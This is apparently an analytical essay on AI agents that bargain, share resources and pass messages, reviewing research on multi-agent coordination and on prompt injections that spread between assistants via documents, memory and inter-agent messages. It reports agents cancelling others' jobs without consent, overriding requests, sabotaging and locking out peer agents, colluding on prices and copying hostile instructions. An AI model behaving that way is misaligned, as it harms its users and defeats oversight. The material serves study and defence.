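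Newer models may have less of this bias, and developers can test for it by showing a model identical offers in different orders. They can also reduce it without a better model by having the assistant's harness hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together. Before the model sees them, ordinary software should remove the offers that fail Ana's firm requirements and sort the rest by total price. Shuffling the offers instead would spread the advantage evenly among the hotels but wouldn't improve the choice.

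The simulation leaves out the problem that limited Project Swap, because its customers are synthetic and their wishes are complete and known from the start. In a real market, agents could be wrong about what people want and also make errors in choosing. The businesses are synthetic too. A real company that discovered the first-proposal bias would have good reason to exploit it, and Anthropic warns in its account of Project Deal that optimising for agents' attention could become a powerful tool.

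### Bargaining repeatedly with the same parties

Ana may never deal with this hotel again, but a hospital, an insurer and a patient-transport company deal with each other repeatedly, so their agents can learn from past behaviour whom to trust. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn whom to trust and whether they then use that knowledge.

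Five agents negotiate over a proposed project. They negotiate five issues, such as budget, location and compensation, with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible packages. Each agent has a private score for every option and a minimum total that it should accept. A package passes if four of the five agree. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail and disguises its obstruction as principled bargaining. The same five agents play 20 games of at most 15 rounds, each with a different version of the problem. In every game, seven to ten packages satisfy all four honest agents, who can pass any of them without the saboteur.

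An agent carries nothing from one game to the next except a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating it. The most reliable across models was an older method called the beta reputation system, in which the language model supplies only the evidence and a fixed formula does the rest:

1. After a game, the model counts each counterpart's good and bad acts. Making a compromise that another party confirms is good, and dropping an endorsement without explanation is bad.
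2. Software scales the counts so that a long game doesn't outweigh a short one.
3. It multiplies the evidence from earlier games by 0.9 and adds the new evidence. This gives a positive total P and a negative total N.
4. The new trust score is (P + 1) / (P + N + 2).

With no evidence, the score is 1/2. Suppose a counterpart cooperates in the first game and obstructs in the next two:

| After game | New evidence (good, bad) | P | N | Trust |
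|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.03 | 1.68 | 0.43 |

After the third game, the good first game still counts, but at 81% of its original weight, so a party can recover from a bad start but can't rely on an old reputation forever. In the other two methods, the model itself rates each counterpart's latest conduct, using a fixed list of measures in one and its own criteria in the other. The new score is 70% of the old score plus 30% of the rating. A counterpart with a score of 0.5 and a rating of 0.2 would fall to 0.41.

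Honest agents quickly identified the saboteur with all three methods. By the fifth game in the main set, they gave it the lowest score in at least 82.5% of their assessments. But agents did not reach significantly more agreements just by knowing the scores. They also needed explicit instructions on how to use them, and even then the benefit depended on the model. In games with one hard bargainer, Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement 45.5% of the time without trust scores and up to 68.5% with scores and instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate scores but benefited less. Its agreement rate rose from 36.5% to at most 52.5% in the same games and did not change significantly in games with two hard bargainers.

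The agents' private reasoning shows why they so often missed the scores a deal would have given them. Typically, an honest agent proposed a package that all the honest agents could accept, but one hard bargainer rejected it, hoping for a better one. The saboteur also voted no, and two rejections block a deal. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognized in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's no vote made its own vote decisive.

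Two further tests support this explanation. When Sarker and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers but kept the instructions, agreement didn't change significantly, so the instructions weren't enough without real information. When they gave Grok the scores it had formed without instructions and then told it how to use them, agreement in the games with one hard bargainer rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so those scores were already good enough to use.

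The problem may be limited to certain models. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini agreed in about 95% of games without any trust scores. That left little room for improvement, so the main results come from two models that negotiated worse. A high agreement rate can also hide bad deals, so a hospital that judged its agent by the number of contracts signed could choose a poor one. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4-Mini agreed in 99.5% of games, but in about two thirds of those agreements a party accepted less than its own minimum.

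### Whose side the agent is on

An agent that understands its principal and bargains competently may still serve someone else's interests, sometimes because the counterparty persuades it to. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop the company set up in its own office, where a Claude-based shopkeeper sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss after employees goaded it. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded another shop agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). People with money at stake would try harder than these customers, who were mostly amusing themselves.

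A price floor set in ordinary software blocks the worst deals, just as a payment provider can enforce Ana's cap. It doesn't prevent a bad deal just above the floor, and it protects the principal only as long as the agent doesn't reveal it. Liu showed that a counterparty that learns the limit can take nearly the whole gain.

Agents built on the same model might bargain less hard with each other than with agents built on other models, which would matter to anyone using one to sell something. In Project Deal, one employee let her agent buy itself a present for under $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that it was Claude, and the seller's agent replied enthusiastically that they would go to "a fellow Claude". The seller may have been happy with $3, and one exchange doesn't establish favouritism. Every agent in Project Deal was a Claude model, so the experiment can't be used to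 compare how agents bargain with their own model and with others.

A conflict of interest is more likely to come from the assistant's maker. Suppose two hotels each charge €180, and one pays the maker €20 per booking. The assistant could steer Ana toward that hotel without lying, by mentioning its quiet rooms and leaving out the other hotel's later checkout.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how much an agent that favours one option can sway people who should be able to resist it. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. For several decisions with two defensible options, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The experts followed the agent on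 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Data analysis differs from bargaining, and people may be warier when their own money is at stake. But the participants were experts who worked through the decisions with the agent, while Ana would see only a finished booking and a sentence of explanation. She also has no second, neutral assistant for comparison. If makers had to disclose their commissions, she would know that the assistant might be biased, but Herdağdelen and colleagues' results suggest that she might follow its advice anyway. Banning commissions on purchases that an assistant chooses would remove the motive for bias, but somebody would have to pay for the assistant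 in another way.

### When an agent is worth using

The best argument for agent bargaining is that most small deals would otherwise never happen. The 69 interviews in Project Deal took less than eleven and a half hours of people's time altogether, or under four minutes for each of the 186 deals. Hardly anyone would spend an evening finding a buyer for a $12 item. Even the buyer who gains only $5.82 with the weaker agent is better off than with no deal. Similarly, Ana might not think it worth an hour on the phone to ask for a swap of nights that the booking terms don't promise.

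The argument is much weaker for rent, wages or a car, which people already bargain over. None of these experiments included a market in which the same people haggled for themselves, so they can't show whether an agent would do better than its principal. If the disadvantage of a weaker agent grew in proportion to the price, which is a large assumption, a tenant whose rent is €900 would pay about €110 too much every month. Landlords let many flats, so they could easily justify paying for the best model. The gap between rival companies' models may also differ from the gap between Opus and Haiku. Yale researchers have compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations, but Newsroom America's announcement, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), doesn't name the winner.

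A marketplace could remove the inequality by supplying equally good agents to both sides. But it would then employ both negotiators, and if it earned a percentage of each sale, it would earn more when they settled on a high price. The marketplace could instead collect each side's limit in secret and set the price halfway between them. The lamp would sell for $22.50, and neither agent's skill at bargaining would matter. But a buyer who reports a limit of $20 instead of $30 brings the price down to $17.50, and if the seller's limit had been $22, the same lie would have prevented a sale that suited both. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's limit is private and it isn't certain that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile sale.

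Fixed prices avoid haggling, so the buyer's agent needs skill only to search well, although sellers' software can still push up prices if it learns to match rivals. Fixed prices are probably better for a hotel room. If the hotel published a fee of €25 for changing the night, Ana would pay €15 more than the lowest fee it would have accepted, but the hotel's agent couldn't charge her €150 after working out that she has to be at the hospital on Wednesday morning.

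## Sharing resources among several people's agents

A published fee sets what Ana pays to change nights, but it doesn't determine who gets the hotel's last room on Tuesday if three guests' assistants try to book it. Agents with different principals often share a limited resource, such as a hotel's rooms, a clinic's calendar or a team's budget. Even if each agent serves its own user faithfully and none tries to harm anyone, the users as a group can end up worse off than necessary.

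Suppose three colleagues share a travel budget of $120, and each needs a $40 ticket. Fares might rise, so each colleague's assistant asks for $60. The budget software grants requests in the order they arrive.

| Request | Asks for | Receives | Needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60 | $60 | $40 | $20 to spare |
| Second | $60 | $60 | $40 | $20 to spare |
| Third | $60 | $0 | $40 | $40 short |

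The third colleague can't travel, although the other two are holding $40 they don't need. None of the assistants has made an obvious mistake. If the software pays out whatever is left when it can't cover a request in full, an assistant that asks for $60 never receives less than it would by asking for $40, whatever the others do. Asking for $40 would only give up the safety margin, and the assistant would still get nothing if the other two had already taken $60 each.

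A single assistant acting for all three colleagues would see that their needs add up to exactly $120. Separate assistants could reach the same result if they compared needs before asking and could rely on each other's answers. If the budget were $100, they would also have to decide who gets less than they need, and none of them has the authority to decide that for the other colleagues.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

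Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured this kind of loss in a project for Anthropic's fellows programme. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated environments:

- A compute budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs queued overnight for a language model, and their shared allowance of tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) is too small for all the jobs.
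- A merge queue. Four programmers each want a fix in a shared codebase before a release, but the one or two test machines can't check every fix in time.
- A clinic. The day is fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient means moving a routine one and finding that person another time.
- A group order. Between 4 and 16 people share a food order with a spending cap, or a booking whose cost they split. One of them has a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

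In each scenario, Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent that served everybody with a team in which each person had a separate agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages. The researchers tested two Claude models from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though only the Claude models ran in all four environments. The table gives their results, and all the teams in it could exchange messages.

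| What the score measures | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: value of merged fixes, as a share of the best plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call: urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
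| Clinic, facts spread over several calls: same measure | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Group order: special request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Without messages, teams scored only 7% and 2% on the compute budget and rarely honoured the special request in a group order. In the clinic, however, where agents could already read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams scored 81% without messages and 70% with them. The loss from using a team instead of one agent also varied a lot between models. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 93% with one agent to 57% with a team when the facts were scattered, while GPT-5.6-terra lost almost nothing when each patient gave all the facts in one call.

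The comparison slightly favours the single agent, because Paliskara and colleagues screened the clinic scenarios to make sure one Sonnet 5 agent could handle them. They released every environment except the merge queue as a benchmark called MAMUBench. The group order is already realistic. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a tool from the delivery company DoorDash lets several people's agents fill one cart.

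### Stalling, overriding and inventing

In one compute-budget scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The jobs all start automatically and together use 320,000 tokens a minute, so they would need about 15 hours to finish. If no agent intervenes, the budget runs out after a little more than five hours, when the typical job is a third done, and unfinished jobs count for nothing. The agents therefore have to stop some jobs early, and the researchers' messages contain enough information to choose which. Nadia's 40 jobs will provide evidence for a launch decision on Monday, Viktor's first few jobs matter more than his later ones, and Rosa writes that Friday would be fine. All of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's ten would use 99 million tokens.

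Teams often didn't make that choice, and agents in larger teams were less likely to act. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took at least one action in teams of four, but only 10%, or fewer than two agents per team, did in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Paliskara and colleagues think this happened because no agent took responsibility for the budget as a whole, and the pattern fits that explanation.

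Other agents intervened too freely. The scenario's rules let anyone cancel anyone's job, and the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher because at least some jobs had been stopped, but a researcher whose job was cancelled may not care about the group's score. A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its labels against human judgements.

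At the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. In one scenario, Dennis, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, calls to move next week's blood test. Over an hour later, his daughter calls about her own inhaler and mentions that a dentist has given him metronidazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect. Together, the calls mean he needs a test that day. When Opus 5's teams missed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run 80% of the time. Opus 5's agents tended to book these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a waiting list or self-care advice, and were also worse at bringing the facts together. Ana's hospital could move her to Wednesday to free her Thursday slot for someone like Dennis.

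In one group order, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks his assistant not to spend the shared budget on expensive gluten-free dishes for him. Two side dishes are enough, and the whole order then costs $91.90, just under the $92 cap. In 65 to 77% of runs, depending on the model, agents edited orders like this in ways that broke the request, for example by adding an item the person had declined. One Sonnet 5 run contained 519 such edits. Agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support, in 58% of Opus 5's runs and 53% of Sonnet 5's, according to a Claude judge. Neither behaviour has been shown to cause the worse results.

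There is more evidence for bad timing. In nearly every completed order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had seen it in only 47 to 67% of cases. In the rest, the message was still waiting when the agent checked out. Agents that had seen the request honoured it 56 to 68% of the time, compared with 19 to 36% for those that hadn't. Some of the failures to honour requests therefore come from the software that delivered the messages, and they might be less common on another platform.

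### Larger groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments from August with groups of up to 80 agents. Groups did well when the work split easily. Forty-five agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's finds. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million, but they were told to search only each project's core code, where the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so it would be worth running both methods.

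Agents had more difficulty with work in which one agent's output depended on another's. Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game for 12 hours. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but merged few because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. All the games were poor, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

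Copies of one model also tend to act alike, which is dangerous when they share a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents sent requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Patients' assistants that all watch a hospital's booking page for a cancellation could cause the same congestion.

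The agents' similarity also made it easy for them to collude. Three to eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board, much as pricing algorithms at petrol stations have learned to.

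Two of the tests concerned whom to believe. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In the other, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all had favored the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that favored the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. More trust would help in the second test but hurt in the first, so telling agents to be more or less trusting in general can't fix both.

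The most serious conflict came from incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged each other's work, sometimes covertly, and some locked the others out. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, sometimes after one agent had won by force. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or never reached a settlement. In the better runs, the agents recognised their instructions conflicted, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in.

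Agents can reach a truce and still fail a user. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. An assistant that gave up Ana's appointment because it lost a contest she had never heard of would have exceeded its authority.

### Earlier failures and newer models

The estimate that miscoordination causes about a third of multi-agent failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studied seven systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, a summary of the work, attributes 44.2% of failures to flaws in the system's design, such as agents that ignore their assigned role, and 32.3% to misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information that isn't passed on. The rest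 were failures to check the work or to stop at the right time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) quotes 42% and 37% instead. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a team of agents fails. The agents also worked for one owner towards one goal, which makes their task easier than that of the assistants working for Darius and his colleagues.

The systems ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Teams with one goal have since become much more capable. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. Anthropic's first attempts at such a proof earlier in the year had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The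 task suits a team unusually well because a computer can check each piece. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) found that on ordinary programming tasks, teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as one agent, and only one of four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in score.

Newer models also seem to respond better to instructions. Cemri and colleagues concluded that prompts alone wouldn't fix most of the failures they saw, but at the simulated clinic, adding three instructions raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Agents had to look for a routine appointment to move before offering anything else, act on facts they heard from a relative, and book before ending the call. The teams then did better than the single agent, which had not received these instructions.

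Agents that can talk to each other don't always do it well. In *CooperBench*, a test of coding agents, success fell by 30% on average when agents worked together, partly because they broke their commitments to each other. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions and found that many of the errors appeared only after agents had seen each other's answers.

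### Who has to agree to a remedy

The remedies differ in what they cost and in whose consent they need, which often decides whether anyone can use them.

| Remedy | Main cost | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| A leader | One more agent, and harm if it leads badly | Every user whose work it can cut |
| Stated priorities | Little computing, but somebody has to rank people's needs | Whoever has authority over the resource; the users ranked last have to accept it |
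| Compulsory reading before acting | A short delay | The platform |
| One shared agent | Users' privacy, and an advocate of their own | Every user |
| A queue, equal shares or an auction | Ignores urgency, or favours those who can pay | The owner of the resource |

When agents shared a compute budget, adding a leader with no jobs of its own to direct the others improved results at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With a leader told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent. That comparison favors the leader, because its instructions warned against splitting the budget equally, while the single agent was told to do its best for everyone. In group orders, letting only a leader check out made no difference, because the leader could miss a message as easily as any other agent.

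**Priorities.** A leader with no guidance made things worse in the hardest merge-queue scenario, which had a single test machine.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team alone | 65% | 55% |
| Leader without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Agents know the release manager's order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Same, and the last fix in the order drops out | 83% | 95% |
| Leader and agents know the order, and the leader drops the last fix | 95% | 96% |
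| One agent for everyone, without the order | 79% | 79% |

Each arrangement that includes the order ran only about five times, so small differences between them mean little. Knowing the order still seems to matter more than having a leader. The order is easy to get where there is a release manager, but the three colleagues with the travel budget may have nobody who can rank their trips, and ranking the trips themselves would reopen the argument.

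For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues had the platform refuse a checkout while the agent had unread messages. When they reran failed orders with this check, 73% of Opus 5's and 62% of Sonnet 5's succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% when they reran them without it. Written house rules raised the share of new orders that honoured the request to 58% and 61%, but agents still overrode each other in most runs. A platform can introduce the check without asking any user, but it would need to limit messages so that one agent couldn't hold up an order indefinitely by sending more.

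A single agent shared by everyone usually did better than a team of agents with no leader or extra instructions, and it probably costs less to run. But it has to know everything relevant about everyone, including Darius's diagnosis, and it no longer argues for him alone. Colleagues may accept that, and Anthropic already offers shared agents for workplaces, which it calls "multiplayer agents" in *Building effective human-agent teams*. Rival companies, or strangers who want the same hotel room, would have no reason to accept it. Serving several people at once is also technically difficult. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice assistants that several people talk to at once, and open-weight models met everyone's goals in fewer than 20% of cases.

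**Allocation rules.** A first-come, first-served queue needs the least information, but it rewards speed. In the simulated merge queue, teams merged their fixes in an order that often had little to do with value. Equal shares remove the reason to ask for too much. In the travel example, each colleague is entitled to $40, and an assistant can have more only if another leaves part of its share unused. If the needs were $20, $40 and $70, the first colleague's spare $20 would go to the third, who would get $60. But a quarter of the compute budget would be 25 million tokens, too few to finish Rosa's 90-million-token job.

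An auction gives the resource to whoever bids most. Suppose the three assistants that want Tuesday's last room value it at €180, €150 and €90 and bid those amounts, and the hotel charges the winner the second-highest bid. The first assistant gets the room for €150. Bidding its true value is its best strategy, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. The guests have to trust the hotel, though, because it could invent a rival bid of €179. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test an auction, so it's unknown how well language models would bid in this setting. A public hospital couldn't reasonably use an auction, because it would give the urgent appointment to the patient with the most money instead of the one on warfarin.

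## Keeping hostile instructions and errors from spreading

Assistants competing for a hotel's last room can do harm without anyone intending it, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately by writing text for an agent to read. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes prompt injection as hiding malicious instructions in content that an agent has to process, such as a web page, an email or another agent's reply. This can work because the model has no fully reliable way to tell Ana's instructions from a stranger's text, which is also why her assistant could become a confused deputy.

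The danger is greatest when one agent combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. Ana's assistant has all three, because it reads her mail, opens hotel pages and sends messages. It couldn't leak her referral letter if it had no access to her mail or couldn't send anything, and an attacker couldn't reach it if it read only what Ana wrote. Even if it couldn't send anything, a hostile page might still get it to delete her calendar. Her errand needs all three abilities, so the practical option is to divide them among separate agents. AirGapAgent does this by keeping the model that talks to the hotel away from the mailbox.

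This combination also weakens a basic protection of the web. Under the same-origin policy, a browser stops code from one website from reading another site's data, so a travel site can't read the mail that Ana has open in another tab. Le Hegaret compares prompt injection to cross-site scripting, an older attack in which an attacker's code runs inside a site that the user trusts. An attack on an agent may not need code. The assistant has legitimate access to both tabs, so ordinary text on the travel page may be enough to make it carry information from one to the other.

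Leading models resist injection better than they did a year ago. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the model's system card (the developer's published test report), adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time with Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% with the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but also says the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Developers test their own models with their own methods, so the results are hard to compare between companies.

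A low success rate also gives less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a small test of agents connected through A2A, in which one injection failed in all five trials. When the researchers repeated it up to 15 times per trial, it succeeded in three of the five.

### Approvals that nobody gave

When several agents work together, hostile text can reach one of them as a message from another. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes how this might happen in a team of six agents that processes financial documents. The compliance agent reads a tool's output, which contains an instruction to approve every request. It sends an approval to the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, and the orchestrator passes the approval on without checking it. A filter on users' messages can't catch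 this, because the false approval originates inside the system.

Paul and Nandy tested 14 types of attack on such a team, with 50 variations of each. They ran every type on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate among the three models.

| Route of the attack | Written rules only | Best single defence | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 19% | 8.4% (screening) | 3.8% |
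| Documents and tool outputs | 43% | 9.5% (screening) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signed messages) | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 4.5% (monitoring of traffic) | 3.4% |

They report that 31.2% of attacks succeeded overall before the defences and 4.2% after, but the figures in the last column average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types. The models are old, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current products. The attacks were also fixed in advance. Paul and Nandy cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

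Misplaced trust between agents is likely to remain a problem after those models are replaced. According to *When Child Inherits* (2026), earlier research found that models which resist a direct injection may comply when a peer agent makes the same request. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that organising agents into a team increased the risk and reversed some safety trends seen in single agents. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor way to judge how safe it will be in a team.

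Newer models still have a version of this problem. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card, notes that Mythos 5.1 resists injection better than before but is relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation that it can't verify. Suppose the hotel's agent tells Ana's assistant that she has already approved a €240 room. The claim is false, but the message contains no suspicious command. The assistant should check for the approval in Ana's signed mandate, which the hotel can't edit, instead of relying on the message.

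### How far an injection can spread

An injection becomes more serious if the agent that obeys it also copies it. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that some of its models had done this during security training. The models copied hostile text into their own emails and files, as a computer worm copies itself between machines (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). The vulnerable models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools and now trains its models to resist such text.

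*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures how far this kind of attack can spread between assistants that are connected only by the documents their users exchange. It simulates 36 workplaces and households in which 3 to 12 people each have a private assistant.

1. The researchers hide hostile text in one document, and one person asks an assistant to read it.
2. The assistant saves the attacker's goal in its long-term memory.
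3. Later, while writing an unrelated document for its user, it includes the goal and the instruction to pass it on.
4. A colleague's assistant reads that document, and the cycle repeats.

In the main version of the attack, the attacker runs an outside service that helps keep the text intact. Without this service, the text degrades as the assistants summarise and reword it. In the table, an assistant counts as infected if its memory contains the attacker's goal. The last column comes from larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents.

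| Model | Assistants infected | Runs with a chain of at least two | Runs with a chain of at least four | Infected, larger simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 90–100% |

In the larger simulations, each assistant infected early on passed the goal to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, and an outbreak grows while that number is above one. Most of the spread came from a few widely read documents and the assistants that wrote them. About 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. One document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after it was written. Clearing an assistant's memory therefore doesn't end an outbreak, because the assistant can pick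 up the goal again from the next infected document it reads.

These rates are for a determined attacker facing unprotected assistants. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 development runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped tuning it for Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about a fifth of the time. Every assistant in a simulation used the same model, so text that worked on one was likely to work on the next. A population with many different models would probably be harder to infect. On the other hand, real offices have far more than 30 people and keep documents for years, which could help an attack spread.

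When agents reword hostile text as they pass it on, this slows some attacks but doesn't remove them. In *AgentWorm* (2026), an order from a "coordinator" turned into a suggestion from a peer as agents passed it along one route, and chains on that route averaged three hops. Hostile text that had reached an agent's configuration file was still there after five restarts in every condition tested.

Ideas can also spread by persuasion, without a hidden command. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents share a coding project and instructed one to win the others over to a cause. Advocacy for whales spread more readily than harmful causes. A belief in the supremacy of AI spread among agents that used DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could contact only one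 other, the cause seldom spread further. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. The researchers consider the risk "real but currently limited".

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Attackers have already tried injection in open communities of agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and was popular with users of OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent that anyone can install. Riegler and Gautam, cited in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, counted 506 posts within 72 hours that contained injections aimed at AI readers. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed the injections or whether any passed them on.

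The best-documented failure at Moltbook was an ordinary security fault. In February the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database, which held about 1.5 million access keys for agents and 35,000 email addresses. The fault didn't depend on any agent misbehaving, and better models wouldn't have prevented it. Moltbook is also poor evidence about how agents behave, because outsiders could edit posts and the site couldn't check that an "agent" was really software. A hostile or bizarre post may have come from a person.

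The OpenClaw platform has had weaknesses in both its add-ons and its default settings. Early in 2026 the security firm Koi checked 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public catalogue and found 341 malicious ones. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenClaw by default saves text to an agent's memory without screening it and lets the agent contact any public website. Whether an agent obeys a hostile post depends on its model, but these defaults determine how long the post's instructions stay in memory and where the agent can send data.

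Hostile instructions can do more harm when an agent can make payments. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes OpenClaw agents that control the keys to a digital wallet. If an injected instruction leads such an agent to transfer cryptocurrency, there may be no bank to reverse the payment. The survey identifies 12 ways a failure in one part of an agent commerce system can cause harm in another, but it labels some of them speculative because few published cases support them.

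### Honest errors along a chain

The hospital's sentence about moving Ana's appointment "forward" led to a mistake that spread to the travel platform and the hotel much as an injection would, even though no attacker wrote the sentence.

Ana's errand has five handoffs: from Ana to her assistant, from the hospital's agent to the assistant, from the assistant to the travel platform's agent, from that agent to the hotel, and from the assistant back to Ana. Suppose each is correct 98% of the time, and an error at one doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The errand then succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). A check that catches four in five errors cuts the error rate at each handoff from 2% to 0.4%, which raises the errand's success rate to about 98% (0.996⁵).

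| Handoffs | No check | Check that catches four errors in five | Check that catches two errors in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 94% |
| 20 | 67% | 92% | 79% |

Errors are often not independent, and then this calculation no longer holds. If the same ambiguous date causes trouble at every handoff, failures will cluster in a few errands, and more than 90% of errands may succeed even without a check. The check may also catch far fewer errors than it appears to. Suppose half of the errors come from sentences that the checking agent misreads in the same way as the agent it is checking. It can then catch only four in five of the other half, or two in five of all errors, and the errand succeeds 94% of the time.

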